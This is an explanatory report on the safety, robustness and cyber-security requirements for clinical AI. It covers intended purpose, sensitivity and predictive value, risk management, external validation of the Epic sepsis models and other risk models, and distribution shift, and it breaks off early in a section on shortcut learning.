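# Safety, robustness and cyber-security requirements for clinical AI

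## What is clinical AI, and what does it mean for it to perform safely?

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that informs or carries out part of a patient's care. In machine learning, developers fit a program to examples, such as past scans, patient records or large bodies of text, instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who are getting worse, look for disease in images and write up consultations. Patients use some systems directly, with no clinician in between. A system's safety depends on what it does, how often it makes mistakes and what happens to the patient as a result.

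### The main kinds of system

A risk alert uses a patient's record to estimate how likely a bad event is, and sends a warning when the estimate passes a set level. The usual example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software checks each inpatient's pulse, temperature and blood results, and messages a nurse when the combination looks dangerous. An image reader checks medical images for signs of disease. For example, an optometrist photographs the retina of a person with diabetes, the software marks signs of retinopathy (damage to the retina's small blood vessels), and the optometrist decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

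Note-writing tools, often called ambient scribes, record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note. One of them, TORTUS, turns a consultation into structured notes and letters. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, included TORTUS in a workshop it held in February 2026 and described in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. The other product at the workshop was Nu, a health coach from the digital healthcare provider Numan. Nu is a language-model adviser, a program that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary sentences. Nu answers patients' questions, but there are advisers of the same type for clinicians. A doctor might type a patient's symptoms into one and get back a list of possible diagnoses.

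An agent also takes actions. For example, MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) describes a scribe that saves its transcript to the patient's record before any clinician has read it, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them.

For safety, these systems differ mainly in how much human oversight there is between the output and the patient. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators agree common terms, sets out a scale of autonomy in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). At the bottom, a user weighs the output before deciding anything. Higher up, the output takes effect unless a supervising user steps in. Above that, the software acts alone only in some cases, for instance by filtering out normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a clinician.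 At the top, no user intervenes. A tool that drafts notes belongs at the bottom and the test-ordering agent at the top, though they may share most of their code, and an update can move a product from one level to the other.

### Intended purpose

Intended purpose is the maker's statement of what a system is for, which patients it is for and who should use it. The American legal term is "intended use". In both Britain and the United States, the label alone does not determine it. Under British law, the instructions and promotional material also count. Under the American rule, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the term refers to the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling, which can be shown by their statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution.

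The purpose decides whether the law treats the software as a medical device. In MHRA's example of two scribes with identical functions, the one offered purely to summarise consultations for the clinician to check is not a device, but the one advertised as software that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is. A disclaimer elsewhere on the website does not change the second scribe's status. The same code will make the same mistakes under either description, but the claim plausibly changes how people use the output, since a doctor who has read that a summary guides diagnosis has more reason to rely on it.

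In the United States, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians have time to check its reasoning. Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device, on several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials discussed examples at a town hall in March 2026 (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test can avoid enforcement of the device rules. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight because the clinician lacks time to examine the reasoning. A sepsis alarm is a device partly for the same reason. Software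 that advises patients cannot qualify for the exemption. A language model for clinicians might qualify if it lets them check the basis of its recommendations and meets the other conditions.

The intended purpose also determines what the maker has to test. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) offers the rule of thumb that a maker should claim only what a trial or other clinical evidence could demonstrate. In its hypothetical example, a maker claims that a retinopathy product monitors "patients with diabetes", but the training data came entirely from people with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 70. The corrected statement therefore limits the product to adults in that age range with confirmed type 2 diabetes, to stage 1 disease, to trained optometrists and to named scanners. It also commits the maker to a sensitivity of at least 97% and a specificity of at least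 88%. If a maker leaves the population vague, the regulator assumes the widest one and expects evidence for all of it.

In a second case from MHRA, a maker builds software to help general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. Its data come from one British centre of excellence, where specialist radiographers use one type of scanner. More than 80% of the patients are women, ages range from 43 to 79, and no general practitioner has tried the software. The maker has to narrow the age range to 45 to 75 and run a new study with general practitioners, and authorisation arrives two years late. Nothing in the case suggests that the model is bad at its intended task, but the maker's evidence is about a different one. IMDRF states more generally that two otherwise identical products with different contexts of use are distinct devices. Nobody can therefore say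 whether a model is safe until someone has specified the patients, users and setting.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system leaves unflagged. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the counts are these:

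| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The nurse who responds to the flags sees only the patients in the top row. Of these 170 patients, 80 (47%) have the condition, a share called the positive predictive value. More than half of the alarms are false, even though the system correctly classifies 90% of healthy patients, because there are nine healthy patients for every ill one.

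The positive predictive value therefore depends on how common the condition is. If p is the share of patients who have it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

On a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same system would flag 8 of them along with 99 healthy patients. Its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%, even though the software is unchanged. One measure also cannot replace the others. On the original 1,000 patients, a system with the invented retinopathy product's 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity would flag 97 true cases and 108 false ones. Its positive predictive value would also be 47%, but it would miss only 3 patients with the condition, compared with 20 for the first system.

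Most systems give each patient a score and flag those who score above a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 patients form 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. With an AUROC of 0.85, the ill person has the higher score in 76,500 of those pairs, ignoring ties.

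AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 20 should turn out to have the condition. If every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model were halved, the AUROC would stay the same because the order would not change. But a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would then treat only patients whose real risk is above 20%, and would no longer treat those whose real risk is between 10% and 20%.

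### From accuracy to safety

All these measures count errors but don't measure their effects on the patient. To describe those effects, device makers use the vocabulary of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. The trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) notes that since the 2019 edition, harm is no longer limited to physical injury and can include the loss of medical information in a security breach.

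Software seldom injures anyone directly. According to IMDRF, its main hazards are wrong, late or missing information. For example, if an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, the faulty note is the hazard. The hazardous situation begins when another doctor relies on the note to prescribe, and the harm occurs if the patient takes penicillin and reacts. Someone may prevent the harm at any step before then, as when the first doctor corrects the draft or the patient mentions the allergy. The risk therefore depends on how people check and act on the software's output, as well as on its error rate.

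If two AI scribes each make one error in every hundred notes, but one misspells clinic names and the other omits allergies, a hospital should not regard them as equally safe. An accuracy test that only counts errors would give them the same result. Delegates at the MHRA workshop also distinguished mistakes about allergies from other mistakes in a summary. They added that an error rate that looks low before launch can still put many patients at risk once the tool is widely used. For example, one error in every 1,000 notes would produce 1,000 faulty notes a year if the tool wrote a million.

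Suppose two risk alerts each miss 20 of the 100 ill patients in the table, so both have a sensitivity of 80%. The first misses patients the nurses were already worried about, which does little damage. The second misses the patients nobody suspected were ill, who were the ones the ward needed it to catch, and the lack of an alert may reassure the staff. To tell the alerts apart, an evaluator has to look at which patients each one missed and what care they got.

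*Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), by a joint group of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, defines safety, as device regulators do, as the acceptability of risks weighed against benefits when the device is used as labelled. Whether an error rate is safe therefore depends on how care would perform without the device. An alert that misses a fifth of cases might be acceptable on a ward that would otherwise miss half, but unacceptable if it replaces a nurse who would have missed a tenth. The definition covers only labelled use. On its own this would be lenient on makers, but the MHRA also requires them to document reasonably foreseeable misuse and design with it in mind.

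The American edition of the standard, AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. Two careful makers could therefore follow the standard fully and accept different levels of risk.

### Who answers for what

The maker states the intended purpose, identifies the hazards, estimates and controls the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It keeps checking the controls for as long as the device is in use. The regulator decides whether the product is a device and how strictly to regulate it, and either examines the evidence or has an independent body do so.

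The hospital chooses the system, fits it into the work of its wards and trains the staff. It has more responsibility for products that device law doesn't cover, including many note-writing tools. AAMI treats the decision whether to rely on a device for a particular patient as outside the standard, because some of these decisions need either the patient's own opinion or a practitioner who knows the patient's state of health.

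This division works best for software that waits for a clinician's decision. The test-ordering agent acts without one, so the maker's general judgement about risk replaces a clinician's judgement about the patient. Delegates at the MHRA workshop asked for clearer guidance on who is responsible for what when people and AI work together, which suggests that practitioners consider the question unsettled.

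### Robustness, resilience and cyber-security

A system that is accurate and acceptably safe under test conditions can still fail when those conditions change, when it stops working, or when someone attacks it. Each possibility requires different evidence. An infusion pump that sets its own doses in intensive care, the example in the University of York's *Validation of safety requirements*, illustrates these differences.

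Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs, patients or settings vary. The pump's maker would have to show that dosing stays correct for frail or very heavy patients, and with other hospitals' monitors. The evidence for the gall bladder software came from only one centre and one type of scanner.

Resilience is the ability to keep care safe when a system fails, is attacked or is unavailable, and it depends on the ward as much as on the machine. The York guidance calls for staff to remain vigilant and able to take over from the pump, which requires training and enough practice to keep up their clinical skills. A hospital can demonstrate this with a drill, but not with a test of the model.

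Cyber-security is the protection of the system, its data and its connections against people who would alter, steal or block them. A pump that doses every patient correctly may still accept commands from anyone on the hospital network, and keeping intruders out does not ensure that it doses children correctly. The consequences of safety and security failures overlap, as IMDRF recognises in placing many software hazards where the two meet. A tenfold overdose does the same damage whether an unusual patient or an intruder triggered it. Safety and security still need separate tests. Testing on a good sample of patients gives a fair estimate of how often the software fails, because patients are not trying to make it fail. That estimate does not cover an attacker, who searches for an input that causes a failure and may need to find only one.

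## How much accuracy is lost between the test set and the ward?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Evaluators studying the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in one hospital system have reported AUROCs as high as 0.87 and as low as 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance. Much of the difference depends on which predictions they counted, so a reported loss is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

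### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' electronic record. In 2018 Epic released a sepsis alert that runs inside the record. The first version is a form of logistic regression. Every 15 minutes, it multiplies items from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a risk score.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alert on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's own documents had given 0.76 to 0.83. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the hospital's alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold,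 the counts were these:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

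Most of the 843 true alerts were for patients whose doctors were already treating them. Wong and colleagues counted only 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one in 38 of everyone flagged. An alert could have helped these patients most.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said Michigan's threshold was relatively low, which suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary ward staff better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and left the AUROC at 0.63.

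### Why the maker's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributed the discrepancy to different definitions rather than a mistake in Epic's analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills, and hospitals differ in what they bill as sepsis. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that used by American public health agencies, and excluded scores that the model produced after a clinician had acted.

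The timing matters because the model's inputs include doctors' orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the model's score rises at a quarter past two, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at four o'clock. An evaluator who compares the score with the formal criteria will credit the model with a warning nearly two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

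University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how a sepsis model's accuracy varied with the timing of its predictions in 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers kept only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up the clinicians' own suspicions. Neither the hospital nor the software changed, so they are unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

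The gap in the 2021 comparison cannot be split up in the same way from that study alone, because Michigan's definition of sepsis, timing and patients all differed from Epic's. The mix of patients does seem to matter. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

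The same threshold can also produce a very different alert rate elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports alerts on 4.9% of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, compared with 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan. Of the 7,183 patients with alerts, 2,253 had sepsis, a higher proportion than at Michigan. But another 3,180 patients had sepsis without an alert, and sensitivity for sepsis within a six-hour window was 14.7%.

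### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic developed it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which is widely used in research and requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Across the health systems, the new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. This time the external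 results were about as good as Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version.

The new version was also better at predicting sepsis before clinicians suspected it, a task the old version had failed at. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or lactate (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

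False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many of its patients with sepsis.

These studies identify sepsis using Sepsis-3, under which a patient has a suspected infection if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert's prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2026 study, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live.

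A silent trial, in which staff do not see the output, avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 from 2024. Its AUROC was 0.89, against 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's own tests. At a sensitivity of 60%, its positive predictive value was 20%, the top of Epic's range. This is good evidence that the second version kept its accuracy, though it was trained partly on the group's own data.

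The choice of definition still affected the result. Using the same scores, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 with criteria based on the federal measure of hospital quality and 0.85 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

The mix of patients may have mattered more. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. A model can easily give a higher score to someone with failing organs than to someone with a sprained ankle, and pairs like that raise the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. A doctor on a ward has to tell these patients apart, so 0.75 is probably a better guide to the model's value there than 0.89.

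The Mass General Brigham results before treatment are also less clear than those from the four health systems. Dutta and colleagues concluded that performance did not deteriorate significantly when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis. That was true for Sepsis-3 when they used cultures and antibiotics as the cut-off, but with the first lactate order as the cut-off, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A separate measure of precision improved at the same time, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so worse predictions may not explain the whole fall.

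### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures count one result per hospital stay, but a nurse sees a series of scores throughout a shift, which may trigger alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compared the two ways of counting in 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine. The model's second version was running silently there, without local retraining.

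The patient-level evaluation used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The hourly evaluation used the highest score from the previous two hours, at each hour of the stay, to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

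Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient overstates a model's accuracy. An evaluator can pick out the eight hours before sepsis only after learning when it began, and false alerts earlier in the same patient's stay are not counted. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left less time for a false alarm. The hourly method that Tuttle and colleagues used also involves arbitrary choices, such as the length of the window. The other two evaluations of the second version found smaller falls when they counted individual predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.86 at the four health systems for sepsis within four hours, and to 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours. Local retraining may explain part of the difference from Tufts, and the method of averaging may explain some of the rest.

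| Evaluation | Version and place | What the evaluators counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First, Michigan | Hospital stays, before clinicians acted | 0.63 |
| University of Michigan, 2024 | First, Michigan | All predictions; those before a blood culture order | 0.87; 0.53 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | First, four health systems | Encounters, before sepsis criteria | 0.65–0.84 |
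| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, retrained, same systems | Encounters, before sepsis criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Second, retrained, Mass General Brigham | All encounters; admissions from emergency | 0.89; 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second, not retrained, Tufts | Hospital stays; hourly predictions | 0.86; 0.62 |

The researchers also disagree about silencing repeat alerts, a common remedy for too many alerts. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend it, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of repeat alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which silences the model during the hours when it would have been right. A hospital that plans to silence repeat alerts should therefore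 test the model with silencing switched on.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first. They have good reason to switch, since the second version did better at every site and every threshold in the four-system comparison. However, none of these evaluations measured whether switching would save lives.

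### TREWS and the effect on patients

The evidence is stronger for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins, because its evaluators followed patients prospectively while staff at five hospitals were seeing and answering the alerts. The review article *Transforming sepsis management* reports that this evaluation covered about 590,000 patients, and that AUROC fell from 0.97 in internal testing to 0.88 in prospective use. It gives a positive predictive value of about 27%, which means nearly three-quarters of the alerts were false.

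*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when clinicians responded promptly to an alert, and that prompt responses were associated with better outcomes. The review rates the analysis in the TREWS outcome study as at high risk of bias.

Nobody assigned patients to prompt responses at random. A busy ward may be slow to answer the alert and also slow to give fluids, repeat blood tests or find an intensive care bed, so its patients would do worse even if the alert had no effect. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if staff responded fastest to the patients closest to death. Researchers can adjust for severity of illness and other recorded factors, but records contain little information about how busy the nurses were.

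Even with perfect adjustment, comparing prompt with slow responses among patients who all had an alert estimates only the benefit of responding promptly. A hospital considering buying the system wants to know how its patients would fare with the system compared with no system, including those who receive unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm and those the system misses.

A before-and-after study of Epic's first version has similar weaknesses. The study reported 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and that a hospital running a sepsis campaign may start to diagnose milder cases. Mortality among patients with a sepsis code would then fall even if every patient had the same outcome as before.

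Randomisation deals with most of this. Al-Juhani and colleagues describe a randomised trial of another machine-learning alert in a single emergency department. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60% under standard care. The alert is the most likely cause of that difference, but the result concerns the speed of treatment in one department and does not show that fewer patients died.

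### Other risk models

Models for kidney injury have a mixed record in new settings, even though the condition is easier to measure than sepsis, which is unusually hard to define. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies of models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function in intensive care. Only 14 of the studies included external validation.

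Some models performed almost as well on outside patients as on their developers' own. One model's AUROC fell from 0.902 to 0.889, and another's fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Others dropped much further, for example from 0.853 to 0.755, or from 0.787 to 0.656.

A model's performance in one external group also may not predict its performance in another. One model scored 0.799 internally, 0.763 in one external group and only 0.676 in a second. If its developers had tested only the first external group, they could reasonably have reported that performance fell only slightly outside the original data.

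Shi and colleagues report that the AUROC of the model that appears to perform best rose from 0.940 to 0.951, but they also list its sensitivity and specificity as 1.000. Those two values would mean the model separated the two groups perfectly and had an AUROC of 1, so the figures can't all come from the same test.

Results for smaller sepsis models fall within the same range. Al-Juhani and colleagues cite qSepsis, which scored 0.86 in the hospital where it was developed and 0.76 in an external group.

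### Eye screening in Thai clinics

AI systems that read medical images face the same risk of losing accuracy on unfamiliar patients and equipment. They can also fail to produce a reading. In a 2020 study of Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics, Beede and colleagues found that the system rejected poor-quality photographs and that network delays held up results. Neither problem was related to the model's accuracy in the laboratory.

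A system's reported accuracy can leave out the images it rejects. Suppose a system detects 97% of retinopathy cases among the photographs it accepts, but rejects one photograph in ten. If rejection is equally likely for patients with and without the disease, the system detects about 87% of all cases. The real figure could be lower, because some eye conditions make it harder to take a clear photograph. Depending on the clinic, staff may repeat a rejected photograph, refer the patient to a specialist or ask the patient to come back. Each option takes time, and a patient who has to travel again may not return.

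A late result can delay treatment even if the reading was accurate, because the clinic has to find any patient who has already gone home.

The second Epic model has a similar blind spot in a patient's first hour, when Epic advises against using its scores without a complete blood count. The four-system study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A hospital with a faster laboratory could detect some of these cases without changing the model.

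### How far the published gaps generalise

Much of the detailed evidence here concerns one product, Epic's model, which evaluators choose because hundreds of hospitals use it and already have its scores in their records. A rarely used alert from a small company might be better or worse, and there may be no independent study of it.

The hospitals that publish evaluations are also unusual. They tend to be large academic centres with their own data scientists. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the second version did worse at the two sites with only specialist referral hospitals than at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals, so published results may understate how well it ranks patients in an ordinary hospital. But an ordinary hospital may have nobody to retrain the model or find the right threshold.

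Selective publication could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers have little incentive to publish when their model fails elsewhere, but journals will want a paper by outsiders showing that a famous product has failed. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Part of a measured gap can also be a statistical artefact. In the kidney review, 37 of the 47 studies developed and compared several models, and Shi and colleagues recorded the AUROC of the best one. The model that scores highest on one set of patients is usually good, but it usually owes a little of its score to chance, so some fall is likely on new patients even at an identical hospital. The studies also reused a few public databases, so they provide fewer than 47 independent tests.

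For AI that reads medical images, the kidney and sepsis figures are a poor substitute for direct evidence, because images vary with the scanner or camera in ways that a table of blood results doesn't. Imaging has strong individual studies, including the randomised MASAI trial in mammography. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of FDA-cleared AI devices which found that most had relied on retrospective studies at a single site. Such a study gives a device's accuracy on the test set, but calculating the gap also requires its accuracy on the ward, and for many devices already in use that figure may not exist.

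## Why does a model fail in a new hospital or a new year, and how can that be tested for?

A clinical model learns patterns that link patient data, such as an image or a set of blood results, to the conditions those patients turned out to have. In a new hospital or a new year, those patterns may no longer hold, or the model may be used on kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. Both are types of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Hospitals need to know which type they have, because a correction that works for one type can make predictions worse under another.

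### Three types of shift

Let x be everything the model receives about a patient, and let y be whether the patient has the condition. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination of findings and condition. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often a set of findings occurs. A risk model estimates p(y | x), the share of patients with those findings who have the condition. On the right, p(y) is how common the condition is, and p(x | y) is how often patients with the condition, or without it, have those findings. Each type of shift changes one of these terms and leaves the term beside it unchanged.

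In covariate shift, the patients or their images change, so p(x) changes, but the same findings carry the same risk as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives scanners from different manufacturers as a common cause. Real changes may not fit this definition exactly. For example, if a new scanner brightens every image, healthy tissue may look the way diseased tissue did on the old one, so the same pixels would no longer carry the same risk.

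Prevalence shift is a change in p(y), how common the condition is. It is typically caused by a new referral pattern. If general practitioners start sending every patient with a cough to a chest clinic, instead of only those who have coughed for weeks, a smaller share of the clinic's patients will have lung cancer. Those who do have it look the same on an X-ray as before. A patient with a given X-ray is less likely to have cancer, but only because the disease is rarer among the clinic's patients.

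In concept shift, the meaning of a finding changes, for example because of a new treatment. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there were vaccines, and would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. A new coding rule can have a similar effect without any change in the patients. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, diagnosis codes introduced during the pandemic worsened the performance of models trained on the older codes.

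Real changes usually mix these types. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a model that outlines brain tumours. It is trained on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of older patients, but hospitals will use it with ordinary scanners and patients of other ages. Image quality, brain size and the mix of tumours will all differ.

### Correcting for prevalence

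In the first section's worked example, a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% had a positive predictive value of 47% when 10% of patients had the condition. If prevalence falls to 2%, the same system flags 16 ill patients and 98 healthy ones out of every 1,000 patients, and its positive predictive value drops to 14%.

When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated Epic's second sepsis model at Tufts Medicine, for example, they found sepsis in 3.3% of hospitalisations. At their chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but a positive predictive value of just 14.5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would have been 36% if sepsis had occurred in 10% of hospitalisations.

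Prevalence also affects each patient's predicted risk, and there is a simple correction. It uses odds, the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

When the prevalence fell from 10% to 2%, the prior odds fell from 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111, to 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.020, so the ratio of new to old odds is 0.18. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying these by 0.18 gives 0.079, a corrected risk of about 7%. The correction works because a patient's odds are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often ill and healthy patients have these findings. The likelihood ratio depends only on p(x | y), which a pure prevalence shift does not change.

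AUROC also depends only on p(x | y), so a prevalence shift alone can't explain falls in AUROC like those in the previous section. Something about the patients, the measurements or the definition of the condition must have changed.

The correction is invalid if the condition has become rarer for reasons the model already takes into account. For example, a hospital might move a model that predicts kidney injury from age and medication to a ward with much younger patients, where the rate of kidney injury is 2% instead of 10% because of their age. A patient on that ward with a predicted risk of 30% still has a 30% risk, and a doctor who corrected it to 7% would be counting the patient's youth twice. Castro and colleagues distinguish between tasks that predict an effect from its causes, as here, and tasks that predict a cause from its effects, such as finding pneumonia from the shadows it leaves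 on an X-ray. The correction suits the X-ray task much better.

A model can also fail when the equipment changes. A new scanner can raise a model's scores much as an increase in disease would. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for prevalence when the scanner caused the rise can badly damage calibration.

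One method for distinguishing a change in disease prevalence from a change in the images themselves does not require the new patients' diagnoses. It first compares the new images with a reference set, using both the model's outputs and a short list of numbers that a separate network computes from each image. If there is a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and resamples the reference set to match it. If the images then no longer differ from the reference set, the cause was prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and another comparison of the outputs indicates whether prevalence changed as well.

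Roschewitz and colleagues needed to compare both the model's outputs and the images to detect shifts reliably. Comparing outputs was better at revealing changes in prevalence. But with 250 mammography examinations from a different mix of scanners, the output test detected only 25% of the shifts, while nearly all the image-based tests detected at least 80%. When the researchers changed the proportion of chest X-rays that came from women, the output test detected less than 5% of the shifts. They created these shifts by resampling public datasets, so a hospital's own changes may be harder to classify.

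Methods that monitor only the images and the model's outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. If vaccinated patients' X-rays look like those of unvaccinated patients but fewer of them die, the images and outputs stay the same, so the shift can only be found by checking what happened to the patients.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail in a new hospital because of shortcut learning, in which it relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it.

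Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

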